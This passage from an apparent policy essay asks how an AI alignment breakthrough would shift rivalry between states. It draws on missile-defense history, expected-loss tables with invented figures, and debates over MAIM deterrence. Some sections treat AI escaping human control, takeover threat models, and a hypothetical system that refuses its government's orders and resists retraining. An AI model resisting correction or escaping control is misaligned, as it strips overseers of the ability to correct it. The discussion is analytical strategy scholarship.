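The overlap is greater if AI systems do the alignment research. They would have to read earlier work, propose explanations for faults, write code, run training experiments and interpret the results. Building a more capable AI requires the same skills and much of the same equipment.

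A laboratory with 1,000 copies of an AI researcher working on alignment could therefore move them to ordinary AI research by changing their instructions. Everything it had done to make them better researchers would carry over. Those skills might even speed up capability research more than alignment research, because it is usually easier to tell that a model is more capable than that it is more trustworthy. An AI researcher can check overnight whether a change raised a mathematics score, but the laboratory may not know for years whether a change made a superintelligence safe.

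Reliable AI researchers would also need less supervision. This is a benefit of alignment, and it would remove one of the main obstacles to an intelligence recursion.

Researchers in a related field, *scalable oversight*, look for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't judge unaided. If developers can tell which of two difficult proofs is correct, they can catch a system that cheats, but they can also reward correct proofs and so train the system to be better at mathematics. Ren and colleagues complain that scalable oversight increasingly means methods for improving performance in mathematics. They may be too dismissive, since a method can raise capability and still be necessary for safety. But a rival who saw a laboratory make a breakthrough in scalable oversight would have good reason to expect more powerful systems soon.

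### Obedience makes a system usable

Alignment research would add power even if it never made a model more intelligent, because a government can use a system for war or coercion only if the system reliably does what the government wants. If the system might ignore orders or pursue its own aims, a general would have to guard against it as well as the enemy.

Suppose a military operation requires an AI system to take 50 steps without supervision. If the system has a 2 percent chance of departing from its orders at each step, it completes the operation correctly only 36 percent of the time. If a better alignment method cuts that chance to 0.1 percent, the system succeeds 95 percent of the time. Its intelligence hasn't changed, but the government can now give it a task that would have been reckless before.

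The same applies to coercion at home. A ruler who wants to suppress a protest needs soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. An army of obedient machines would remove that check. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that whoever controlled an aligned system far more capable than humans could take control of everyone else, and that probably nobody can be trusted with that much power. People trying to misuse a badly aligned system might not be able to carry out their plans.

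A missile shield's ability to destroy satellites is a by-product. The shield could in principle stop every missile without threatening a satellite, so an agreement not to test or use it against satellites would leave its purpose intact. Alignment can't be separated from usefulness in the same way, because the control that makes a system safe for its owner also lets the owner use it against others. In this respect, an alignment method is more like the shield as a whole than like a laser with a second use, because the shield also helps an attacker by doing what its designers intended.

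An alignment method may also be useful for coercion long before it is good enough to align a superintelligence. A poor missile defense could still be an excellent anti-satellite weapon. Similarly, a method too unreliable to trust with a superintelligence might still make drones or hacking systems obedient enough to use in a war, where a few failures would be tolerable.

### Can an aligned system refuse?

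Developers can reply that alignment doesn't have to mean obeying whoever is in charge. Companies already train models to refuse dangerous requests, using RLHF or a variant called constitutional AI, in which another AI model supplies the feedback. In principle, a system could refuse to help its owner seize power or start a war.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make this reply more precise by defining alignment as agreement between an AI system's goals and those of some group, the *alignment target*. A system aligned to one government has no reason to spare anyone outside it, but the target could instead include everyone whose interests matter morally, and then serving it would leave nobody out. They conclude that the definition of alignment doesn't by itself imply a danger of misuse.

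They also distinguish *dynamic* alignment, in which a system's goals change along with its target's, from *static* alignment, in which the goals match now but won't follow later changes. A statically aligned system would be harder for a ruler to redirect. But if the ruler's goals later changed, the system could work against the ruler, which is the problem alignment was supposed to solve.

The best counter-reply is that the state chooses what its AI is trained to do. Refusals are designed mainly to stop users, but a government with its own project designs the system, so it can train a new one to serve its aims or retrain an old one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report that even a tiny amount of further training can undo the behavior that current methods instill. They also quote the developers of constitutional AI, who admitted that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

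A better alignment method might make an AI system's refusals last, but the same method could probably also produce a system whose obedience lasts. If developers learned to give a system a goal that nobody could train away, a government could use that knowledge to make obeying its orders the permanent goal.

A government could build a system that would refuse even the government's own orders and resist being retrained. Few governments are likely to want this, since to them it would look much like losing control. A government in a race would have even less reason to choose it, because a rival's system might not refuse orders.

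The reply is stronger while private companies build the most powerful systems. A company can choose a broader target than its government would, and a government that wanted an obedient version would need the company's cooperation or its models. This could delay misuse and make it more visible. Anyone making a claim about a laboratory's breakthrough should therefore state who could retrain the system.

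### Techniques that add little power

Some techniques make an AI system safer without giving its owner much more power. The table gives a rough judgment of each technique, assuming that a state applies it to all its AI systems.

| Technique | Effect on capability | Effect on the owner's ability to coerce others |
|---|---|---|
| Removing knowledge useful for weapons | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| Keeping the system on a closed network | Limits what the system can do | Mostly lowers it, but may let the owner use a system it doesn't trust |
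| Making the system harder for outsiders to trick | Little effect | Raises it slightly, because enemies find the system harder to turn |
| Independent testing | No direct effect | Raises it only if good results make the owner more confident |
| RLHF and similar training | Makes existing abilities easier to use | Raises it |
| Scalable oversight | Can raise it | Raises it |
| Automated alignment research | Raises it, if the systems become better researchers | Raises it |

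Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend more work on robustness, on controlling systems that may be misaligned, and above all on governance. They also suggest building AI that follows learned rules of thumb instead of planning, or that has goals with a definite end. For example, a system asked to cure one disease is less dangerous than one asked to maximize health forever, if it can be relied on to stop once the disease is cured.

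Such limits would make a system less useful, so a state in a race has less reason to adopt them. It would gain more from a technique that let it trust a powerful system with difficult work. Such a state is therefore likely to be most willing to fund the safety techniques that add the most power.

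## Work out what the rival gains, loses and can see

A missile shield protects only the country that owns it, whereas a working alignment method also helps the owner's rivals, because an AI system that escaped human control could harm every country. But those rivals still face a powerful AI system under someone else's control.

Whether a rival should welcome a breakthrough depends on how it compares these two dangers and on how much more willing the breakthrough makes its owner to go ahead. The rival also has to detect the breakthrough, which is much harder than counting interceptors.

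### The rival's expected loss

Call the state with the method the leader. Let *q* be the chance that the leader goes ahead with superintelligence, and *p* the chance that it keeps control if it does. The rival loses *L* if the AI escapes control, and *D* if the leader keeps control and dominates everyone else. (In Tan's formulas, *D* stood for the harm from a catastrophe.) The rival's expected loss is

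Expected loss = q × ((1 − p)L + pD)

All the figures in this example are invented. In the table below, *L* is 100. Before the breakthrough, the leader has a 10 percent chance of keeping control. It knows this, so it is only 10 percent likely to go ahead. The breakthrough raises its chance of keeping control to 90 percent.

| Rival's loss from domination (*D*) | Expected loss before the breakthrough | Afterwards, if *q* stays at 10% | Afterwards, if *q* rises to 80% | Highest *q* that leaves the rival no worse off |
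|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 90% |
| 20 | 9.2 | 2.8 | 22.4 | 33% |
| 60 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 51.2 | 15% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 10% |

In these examples, the method harms the rival only if the leader becomes more willing to go ahead. If the leader's willingness stays the same, the expected loss for a rival that rates domination at 60 falls from 9.6 to 6.4. If the leader becomes 80 percent likely to go ahead, that loss rises to 51.2 instead. A rival that doesn't mind domination at all still gains slightly, because the better method outweighs even an eightfold increase in the leader's willingness.

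*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, suggests that a rival's survival is at stake whether or not the leader keeps control, as in the last row. There *p* drops out of the formula, and the expected loss is 100 times *q*. A better method changes how the rival would be ruined but not how badly, so the expected loss rises from 10 to 80 only because the leader is now more willing to proceed.

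Two papers give some support for assuming that *q* rises with *p*. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal pace of development and a faster one that neglects safety. The countries are more likely to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the risks they perceive, and an alignment breakthrough lowers one of those risks. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly says in a footnote that learning that a takeover by misaligned AI is unrealistic may make catastrophic misuse more likely.

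A leader that hurried could also lose some of the control its method had gained. If haste cut *p* from 90 to 70 percent, the expected loss for a rival that rates domination at 60 would rise from 51.2 to 57.6.

The jump in *q* from 10 to 80 percent assumes that fear of losing control was holding the leader back, and at the end of 2026 neither government showed much sign of being held back by that fear. If the leader was already 70 percent likely to go ahead, the breakthrough raises *q* only from 70 to 80 percent. The expected loss of a rival that rates domination at 60 would then fall from 67.2 to 51.2. The rival would be worse off only if it rated domination above about 85. So when a race is already under way, a breakthrough by the leader may leave the trailing side better off.

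### Could superintelligence disarm the rival?

Estimates of *D* differ widely. Abraham and colleagues give the country that comes second a positive payoff, because it can adopt AGI once the other has developed it. That would make *D* negative. Tan assumes that the first state with aligned AGI would dominate the other in every field and leave it unable to threaten a second strike. Much of this disagreement is about whether the rival's nuclear weapons would still protect it.

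In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They think the ability to invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else would matter more than any single weapon.

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) discusses a more specific scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He claims that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. If he is right, the leader in AI would quickly become the world's only nuclear power and could demand tribute or annex large parts of the globe.

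Goldstein and Salib aren't sure he is right. Nuclear weapons are simple by modern standards, and nobody can hack them directly because they aren't on a network. Physics limits how much of a submarine's engine noise any sensor can pick up through churning seawater. A government that feared for its arsenal could also let more people order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless somebody keeps stopping it. It could also threaten to cause a nuclear winter by setting off a hidden stockpile in a remote place. Goldstein and Salib consider these measures extraordinarily dangerous, partly because they make an accidental launch more likely.

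### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence would last

The political scientist James Fearon gives a fuller argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. To escape deterrence, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed practically all the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defense. Fearon thinks superintelligence is unlikely to provide either.

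A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile missiles, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. That would take thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Parnas made much the same objection to trusting SDI. Suppose a superintelligence had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 12 missile submarines. If the failures were independent, its chance of destroying all 12 would be only 54 percent.

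The rival could also make the task harder by adding decoys or moving its missile submarines into large lakes where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. A general could choose an attack route by flipping a coin in private, so no amount of intelligence would reveal the result in advance.

Fearon seems to find a perfect missile defense even less likely, and he doubts it would be enough. If smugglers can get huge volumes of drugs across a border, they might also be able to smuggle in small nuclear devices, so the rival could hide some in the leader's cities beforehand.

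Fearon uses North Korea as an example of what nuclear weapons do for a weak state. It has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He says a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker.

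Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But he points out that if we can imagine any ability that physics allows, no policy could protect anybody.

Fearon's argument is persuasive about invasion, with two reservations. First, many of his countermeasures take time, so the rival has to know in advance that it needs them. Second, he mainly asks whether the leader could be confident that a first strike would succeed, and a frightened leader may strike without that confidence. Kent's work on first-strike stability suggests that striking first can look attractive in a crisis even if some of the other side's warheads would get through. Fearon also thinks that mutual fear in a crisis is a more likely danger than a premeditated attack.

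Nuclear weapons also don't protect everything a state values. Goldstein and Salib expect that if the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the globe. For example, it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

If deterrence holds, a rival might therefore rate domination at 20 instead of 100. In the example, its expected loss would still more than double, from 9.2 to 22.4, if the leader became 80 percent likely to go ahead. So the rival can have reason to dislike the breakthrough even if Fearon is right.

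### What would China expect?

A rival's beliefs about *D* matter more than the truth for predicting what it will do. Karl Mueller of RAND makes this point in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He also suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, because they expect China to be better at using it. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private American laboratory.

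In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect near-total disempowerment. The case that it would rests largely on the idea that an intelligence recursion would turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. But Delaney also thinks that even an early superintelligence would probably leave dozens of Chinese warheads able to retaliate.

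That figure may be weaker evidence about nuclear deterrence than it seems. Delaney counts China as nearly disempowered if the Communist Party loses power or if China merely stops being a great power. China could stop being a great power even if all its missiles still worked.

The size of the lead matters too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead of any single step in capability would let a state dominate its rival. The leader might need to be, say, fifteen steps ahead, and a rival that can steal its models may never fall that far behind. A state could therefore see the same alignment method as a minor threat when it is months behind but as a threat to its survival when it is years behind.

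Promises from the leader would not reduce *D* much. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a version without this safeguard. But he thinks the United States may be unwilling to restrict itself that much.

### What the rival can see

A missile shield is hard to hide. Its radars are large, its interceptors sit in silos or on ships, and its makers test it in the open. A rival may not know how well the shield works, but it knows the shield exists and roughly how big it is. An alignment method could be easier to hide, because it could be a change in how a laboratory trains its models that fits in a few pages and runs on computers the laboratory already has.

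Rendall and colleagues note that governments can't easily count AI as they can planes or missiles, so they are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that anyone could tell from outward signs alone even whether a country was using its computers for civilian or military purposes.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) raises this problem as an objection to MAIM. Spies can count chips and datacenters, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts, in many laboratories at once,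 and to be hidden by secrecy and disinformation. An alignment method may be even harder to detect than these advances, because it may not require extra chips.

A Chinese breakthrough might stay secret longer than an American one. Arnold considers American laboratories' security shockingly lax and Chinese laboratories much harder to infiltrate, although leading Chinese firms increasingly publish their models.

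A rival can also watch what the leader does. OpenAI announced both its pauses and its restarts in 2026. If a laboratory suddenly lifted its restrictions, a rival could infer that the laboratory had become more confident or was afraid of falling behind.

How much the rival needs to know depends on *D*. If it considers domination as bad as runaway AI, it only needs to know whether the leader will go ahead. If it would much rather face a controlled AI than an uncontrolled one, it also has to judge whether the method works.

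### Four ways to misread a breakthrough

Suppose the rival rates domination at 60 and can stop the leader's project for certain by sabotaging it. Sabotage costs the rival 30, including the risk of war, so it should attack if it expects to lose more than that by waiting. With the same invented figures as before, it could go wrong in these ways:

| What happened | Loss the rival expects if it waits | Loss it really faces if it waits | The rival's mistake |
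|---|---|---|---|
| The leader believes a false claim. The rival sees that the claim is false and assumes the leader will hold back. | 9.6 | 76.8 | It waits. |
| The leader announces a success that it doesn't believe in. | 51.2 | 9.6 | It attacks. |
| The leader conceals a real success. | 9.6 | 51.2 | It waits. |
| The leader publishes a modest advance, and the rival takes it for a breakthrough. | 51.2 | 9.2 | It attacks. |

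The most dangerous case is a false claim that the leader believes. The rival's scientists may correctly conclude that the method doesn't work, and its government may relax when it should be assessing how confident the leader is in the method. The leader acts on that confidence, so it is now 80 percent likely to build a system that it has only a 10 percent chance of controlling.

A leader might also exaggerate on purpose. A company could do so to attract investors, and a government to impress its allies. Either might overlook how a foreign intelligence service will interpret the claim.

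Concealing a real success is tempting because announcing it could invite sabotage. The rival then loses time it could have used to hide its submarines or add decoys. If it later discovers the secret, it may take the secrecy as evidence of a plan to dominate.

The last row assumes that the published method raises the leader's chance of keeping control from 10 to 20 percent, which isn't enough to change the leader's plans. If the rival did nothing, it would be slightly better off. But a foreign analyst who sees a confident press release and then notices the laboratory has stopped publishing on the subject could easily suspect a bigger advance.

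A rival can have reason to attack before it is sure of a breakthrough. With these figures, sabotage is worthwhile once the rival thinks it 49 percent likely that the leader has made a breakthrough and will act on it. If the rival rates the harm of domination at 100, 29 percent is enough. If it rates that harm at 60 but could succeed with a quiet cyberattack, losing 12 instead of 30, 6 percent is enough. A rival will therefore act on weaker evidence when it thinks domination would be worse or when it would lose less by sabotage.

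### The hair trigger and the reply

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of this kind of situation, calling it a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in a passage that Mazarr quotes in his later essay. Each side would scrutinize the other's AI work almost to the point of paranoia, because neither would know when the critical moment had come. Arnold describes how this could spiral, since each side has a reason to attack first if it thinks the other might attack on suspicion.

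The RAND authors had other objections. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. And a side that reached superintelligence before the attack came could prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja report a further argument, that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as it would by having the project sabotaged. If so, the threat gives it little reason to stop. (Mazarr would rather make AI projects and society resilient than threaten attacks, as would Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.)

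Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, because states that can't see what their rivals are doing will be tempted to attack early. With MAIM's agreed ladder of escalation, a small act of sabotage could at least serve as a warning before a large one. A state that ignored the warnings would have to spend money protecting its project and would reveal its intentions.

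Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Delaney doubted that states could reliably identify and punish an attacker, as nuclear deterrence requires. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on punishment, because a state that expects sabotage may hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible.

MAIM didn't create the observability problem, but a standing threat to attack makes each mistake more harmful. The escalation ladder only partly solves this. Its lowest steps carry little risk, so a state can take them on slight evidence, though a needless cyberattack is much easier to forgive than a needless missile strike.

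Delaney doubts that MAIM's threats would work as often as its proponents hope. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect disempowerment. If it did, he thinks it about 60 percent likely that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then about 60 percent likely that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates give the whole sequence about a 25 percent chance. Delaney presents them as his own judgments, but a country leading in AI that accepted them would conclude that sabotage probably wouldn't stop it.

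Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer to Arnold is to make an intelligence recursion the redline for the threat. Inspectors have at least a chance of detecting a recursion, because it is something a laboratory does, but they can't inspect a government's confidence. David Abecassis objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years.

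An alignment breakthrough would weaken this redline in another way. As long as both sides fear an uncontrolled recursion, each has its own reason to want a ban. A leader that trusts its alignment method will think its own recursion would be safe, and so that the ban no longer applies to it. A rival that fears domination will want the ban as much as before, so the two governments would disagree about the redline just when they needed it.

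## Forecast the response from the record of missile defense

A rival that fears the leader's alignment method has to choose a response. No government has faced that choice yet, but since the 1960s several have responded to missile shields that might have weakened their nuclear deterrents. They usually improved their own weapons so that enough warheads would still get through. None attacked another country to stop it from building a shield.

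This record suggests that a rival would race rather than attack. But the governments that feared missile defenses could restore their nuclear threat fairly cheaply, and they had years to do it. A rival that feared an alignment breakthrough might have neither a cheap response nor years to carry it out, so the record is a better guide to arms racing than to the danger of a preemptive attack.

### The Moscow system and multiple warheads

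The Soviet Union began building its missile defense around Moscow in the early 1960s and had 64 interceptors there by about 1970. But according to Sankaran's *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense* (2025), the Pentagon planned throughout the 1960s against a "greater than expected" threat, meaning a Soviet defense stronger than even the highest American intelligence estimates. McNamara said in April 1967 that the evidence made little difference, because planners had to assume that a limited system might become a very capable one. Some analysts also worried that a chain of Soviet sites named after Tallinn was for missile defense, but the sites turned out to be for shooting down aircraft.

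The main American response was the *multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle*, or MIRV, which lets one missile send warheads to several targets. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told a Senate committee in 1968 that the country had acquired MIRVs to stay ahead of anything it could imagine the Soviets doing. From 1970 the United States put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles and about ten on each of 496 Poseidon submarine missiles, for a total of about 6,600 warheads.

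If every Soviet interceptor had destroyed one warhead, 64 extra warheads would have cancelled out the Moscow system, so the shield the Soviets built explains very little of the increase in U.S. warheads. Fear of a future shield explains more, but the Air Force also wanted to hit more Soviet military targets. The United States kept deploying MIRVs after the 1972 treaty limited the Moscow system to 100 interceptors.

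MIRVs also made a first strike more attractive. A missile with ten warheads can attack five silos with two warheads each, so an attacker can use one missile to destroy five. In 1983 Reagan complained about the Soviets' ability to destroy American silos. Much of that ability came from the MIRVs they had put on their own missiles in the mid-1970s. The Soviets might have developed MIRVs anyway, but the United States had justified MIRVs as a way to preserve deterrence, and they made a crisis more dangerous for both sides.

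### Britain's Chevaline

The Moscow system was a much bigger problem for Britain. One British submarine on patrol carried 16 Polaris missiles with three warheads each, and those 48 warheads were fewer than the interceptors around Moscow. British governments wanted to be able to destroy the city without American help. In the early 1970s they started a secret project, Chevaline, that replaced one of the three warheads on each missile with decoys and the equipment to release them. A submarine then had only 32 warheads, but Soviet radars would have had to find them among many decoys.

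The British government told Parliament about Chevaline in January 1980, when the project's expected cost had reached about £1 billion, several times the original estimate. Chevaline entered service in 1982.

The Soviets built their shield mainly against American missiles, yet it led Britain to spend a billion pounds. An alignment breakthrough in the United States could likewise provoke countries other than China, including some American allies.

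### Soviet programs after 1983

Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, used official Soviet documents to study the response to SDI in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017). He found that Soviet leaders took the program seriously and approved a large package of military research, but soon saw that they could avoid a technological race with the United States. They concentrated on missiles that could get past a defense and on anti-satellite weapons, both of which would be cheaper than a matching shield.

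Some of this work had started before Reagan's speech. Soviet engineers had been designing a laser battle station since the 1970s, and in May 1987 they launched a mock-up, which failed to reach orbit. A design bureau that wanted money for an old project had a strong incentive to present it as an answer to SDI.

Podvig also rejects the popular claim that SDI helped end the Cold War by setting the Soviet Union a challenge it couldn't meet. He concludes that SDI complicated arms control and did not discourage Soviet investment in ballistic missiles. Some Soviet projects outlasted SDI. Russia's Avangard, a glider that maneuvers at very high speed toward its target, descends from a Soviet design of the late 1980s. It entered service in 2019, more than 25 years after the United States gave up SDI.

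### Russia after 2002

In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented Avangard and several other new weapons, and said Russia had developed them because the United States had left the ABM Treaty in 2002. One was Poseidon, a fast, long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo that steers itself and avoids missile defenses altogether. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks Russian worries about American defenses and the American withdrawal seem to have contributed to Poseidon's development.

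The United States then had 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, while Russia had about 1,400 deployed strategic warheads. Either Russian planners were preparing for a much larger American missile defense, or they were using it as an excuse for weapons they wanted anyway.

Sankaran gives a good reason to take the first explanation seriously, which he calls "technology creep". American governments of both parties promised for years that their defenses were meant for countries such as North Korea, while developing better radars, ships and interceptors that they might quickly turn against Russia or China. When Russian officials worried that a ship-based interceptor called the SM-3 could hit intercontinental missiles, American officials ridiculed the idea. In November 2020, the United States successfully tested the SM-3 against such a target. A laboratory that promises to use its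 alignment method only for modest systems should expect similar disbelief.

Russia responded to U.S. missile defense by building different kinds of weapons instead of more of the same ones. It had far fewer deployed warheads in 2018 than in 2002 because it was also observing arms-control limits.

### China's buildup

The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile of nuclear warheads in the low 200s in 2020 and at more than 600 in 2024, and it expects more than 1,000 by 2030. In 2021, independent researchers used satellite images to find about 300 new missile silos under construction in China.

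A small American missile defense matters far more to China than to Russia. Suppose China had 100 warheads that could reach the United States and an American first strike destroyed 90 percent of them. The United States could then fire four of its 44 interceptors at each of the remaining ten. From an arsenal of 600 warheads, 60 would survive, more than the number of interceptors. The 90 percent figure is invented, but the example shows why a defense that hardly affects a rival with a large arsenal can look dangerous to one with a small arsenal.

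Chinese officials have complained about American missile defenses for years, including in 2016, when the United States decided to deploy the THAAD system in South Korea. But they have said little about why they are building so many weapons. They may also want to protect their forces from accurate conventional missiles, discourage American intervention over Taiwan or match the other great powers.

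### Golden Dome

China's buildup began years before Trump ordered Golden Dome, so Golden Dome can't have caused it. The project could still make China build more. In May 2025 Russia and China issued a joint statement calling Golden Dome deeply destabilizing, but they had made similar complaints about earlier American defenses, and complaining again required no sacrifice.

The size of the shield remains unclear. At a Senate hearing on 29 September 2026, Senator Angus King complained that the public still didn't know what it would protect, according to MeriTalk's *Sen King* (2026). The program's director, General Michael Guetlein, had said in March that the shield would cost $185 billion and be complete by 2035, seven years later than first planned. The Pentagon hasn't published its full design, so the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) used a hypothetical system based on Trump's order and estimated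 a cost of $1.2 trillion over 20 years. A study by the American Enterprise Institute estimated $3.6 trillion over 20 years, according to Wilkins's *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (2026).

Most of the CBO's figure is for weapons in orbit. According to ПРАЙМ's *В конгрессе оценили стоимость создания системы ПРО "Золотой купол"* (2026), the CBO's system would have 7,800 satellites costing $720 billion over 20 years and could stop ten intercontinental missiles launched at the same time. That is 780 satellites and $72 billion per missile. The system needs so many because satellites move, and only a few are close enough to any launch site at a given moment.

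Suppose a rival can build a new missile for $500 million, which is probably a high estimate. If the shield's cost rises in proportion to the size of the salvo, the defender would have to spend $72 billion to stop one more missile. The cost-exchange ratio is about 0.007, far below Nitze's threshold of one. This calculation leaves out the shield's three other layers, and satellites could do better against missiles launched at different times, but no plausible correction would raise the ratio to one.

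The Pentagon was still a long way from deploying such weapons at the time of the hearing. It had given SpaceX contracts worth $4.16 billion for tracking aircraft from space and $2.29 billion for a communications network, according to La Nación's *Estados Unidos lo reveló en 2025*. UNN's *"Trump's Golden Dome" Could Become a Trillion-Dollar Bet* reports that it had also allocated $3.2 billion for prototypes of space-based interceptors. But Guetlein said he would not deploy them unless they were affordable and he could build enough of them. China and Russia therefore have until about 2035 to prepare for a shield that may be much smaller than Trump promised, and they could easily do so by adding missiles.

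### Did the shields cause the responses?

The belief that one side's missile defenses cause the other's buildup has serious critics. Wohlstetter argued in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974) that the United States had not been racing. In constant dollars, its spending on strategic forces fell from over $19 billion in the peak years of the late 1950s and early 1960s to $6.77 billion in 1974, an average drop of about 8 percent a year from 1961. The total explosive power of its weapons peaked at two and a half times the 1972 level.

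Wohlstetter also disputed the idea that American planners exaggerated every threat. He examined 51 official predictions about Soviet missiles and bombers and found that in 49 cases the Soviets had deployed more than the midpoint of the predicted range. Fear of a threat did not always lead to a buildup, either. McNamara decided against a heavy shield because he expected the Soviets to respond to it.

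These figures rule out a simple spiral in which each side always spends more. However, the 51 predictions were about Soviet offensive weapons, and Sankaran's "greater than expected" threat was a Soviet defense. Planners could easily have underestimated Soviet offense while exaggerating Soviet defense.

A rival can respond strongly to a shield even while its budget falls, if the response is cheap. Putting more warheads on a missile costs much less than building more missiles. Wohlstetter himself wrote that the American shift from bombs to missiles was "basically a response to the formidable growth of Russian air defenses". He saw this as evidence that new technology can replace larger numbers of weapons, but it is also evidence that a defense can change which weapons its rivals build, even while their spending falls.

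Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne make a narrower objection in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021), a study for the National Institute for Public Policy. They accept that the two countries influenced each other, but deny that American programs were the main cause of Soviet ones. They found no evidence that American restraint led to Soviet restraint, and many of the former officials they interviewed cited the remark by Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". They also cite a 1995 Pentagon study which concluded that the Soviets responded to American advances in technology, but that the size of their buildup depended mostly on the needs of their own arms industry.

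The interviews are weak evidence, since many of these officials had worked on the programs that critics blamed. Trachtenberg also testified at the September hearing, where he called for Golden Dome to be "expansive". But the 1995 study fits the rest of the record well, because shields seem to have influenced the kinds of weapons rivals built more than how many they built.

The case for a causal link is stronger when the response started after the shield and was useful mainly for defeating it:

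| Response | Did it start after the shield became a worry? | Was it mainly useful against a shield? | How much the shield probably explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| American MIRVs | Yes | No, they also hit more targets | The early justification, but not the final number |
| Chevaline | Yes | Yes | Nearly everything |
| Soviet programs after 1983 | Some did | Partly | The choice of countermeasures and some of the money |
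| Russian weapons presented in 2018 | Some began in the 1980s | Mostly | A good deal of the design |
| China's buildup | Yes, but it started before Golden Dome | No | Some of it, but nobody outside China knows how much |

A forecast about AI needs the same comparison with what would have happened anyway. If China was already going to double its computing power, a doubling after an American alignment breakthrough would not be evidence that the breakthrough had any effect.

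### Why nobody attacked

The worried government did not attack in any of these five cases. That is encouraging, but five cases are too few to establish that the risk is small. Even if each government had a 45 percent chance of attacking, there would still be a 5 percent chance that none did. The cases also weren't independent, since the same two superpowers were involved in most of them.

The governments also had good reasons not to attack. Attacking a nuclear power could have led to the destruction they were trying to deter. None of the shields was close to disarming a superpower, and if one had been, adding warheads and decoys would still have been much safer than starting a war. Fear of a shield may have led to arms racing instead of preemption largely because this response was cheap. If so, a rival without a cheap response might behave differently, and the record contains no example of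 such a rival.

Attacks on nuclear weapons programs may be a better guide to sabotage. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Each attacker feared a capability that would be hard to counter later. But none of the targets had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, before China had tested a bomb, and decided against it.

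Together, these cases suggest that a missile strike on American or Chinese datacenters is unlikely, while a cyberattack is much easier to imagine.

### Which responses carry over to AI

Adding warheads has no real counterpart in AI, because nothing a rival builds can restore the leader's fear of losing control of its own AI. Decoys wouldn't help either, because an alignment method doesn't work by identifying incoming weapons. Tampering with the leader's safeguards could make its system dangerous again, but that system might harm the rival too, as Rehman warned.

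If the leader used superintelligence to build a better missile shield, the rival could add warheads, as the Soviets planned to do in response to SDI, and these could still protect it from conquest. But the added warheads would not stop a leader that had held back only because it feared its own system from building that system. They would limit what the leader could do with it afterwards.

The rival would have four other main responses to choose from, and it could combine them.

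**Copying or stealing the method** seems the most likely response. States have copied shields before. The Moscow system added to the pressure on McNamara to build an American one. An alignment method would probably be much easier to copy than a shield, and more useful to the rival, because it would protect the rival from its own AI systems whatever the leader did. Unfortunately, it would also remove the rival's own reason for caution. Both states might then race without fear of losing control, although each would be less likely to cause a disaster by accident.

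**Racing harder** is also likely, especially if the rival thinks coming second would be disastrous. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes six runs of an exercise in which American participants learned that China had started a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Participants who believed the first state to reach AGI would have a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. The players were Americans in an invented crisis, so this is only suggestive evidence about Chinese leaders. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) tries to distinguish leads that reinforce themselves from leads that soon disappear, and a rival that expects the lead to disappear has much less reason to hurry.

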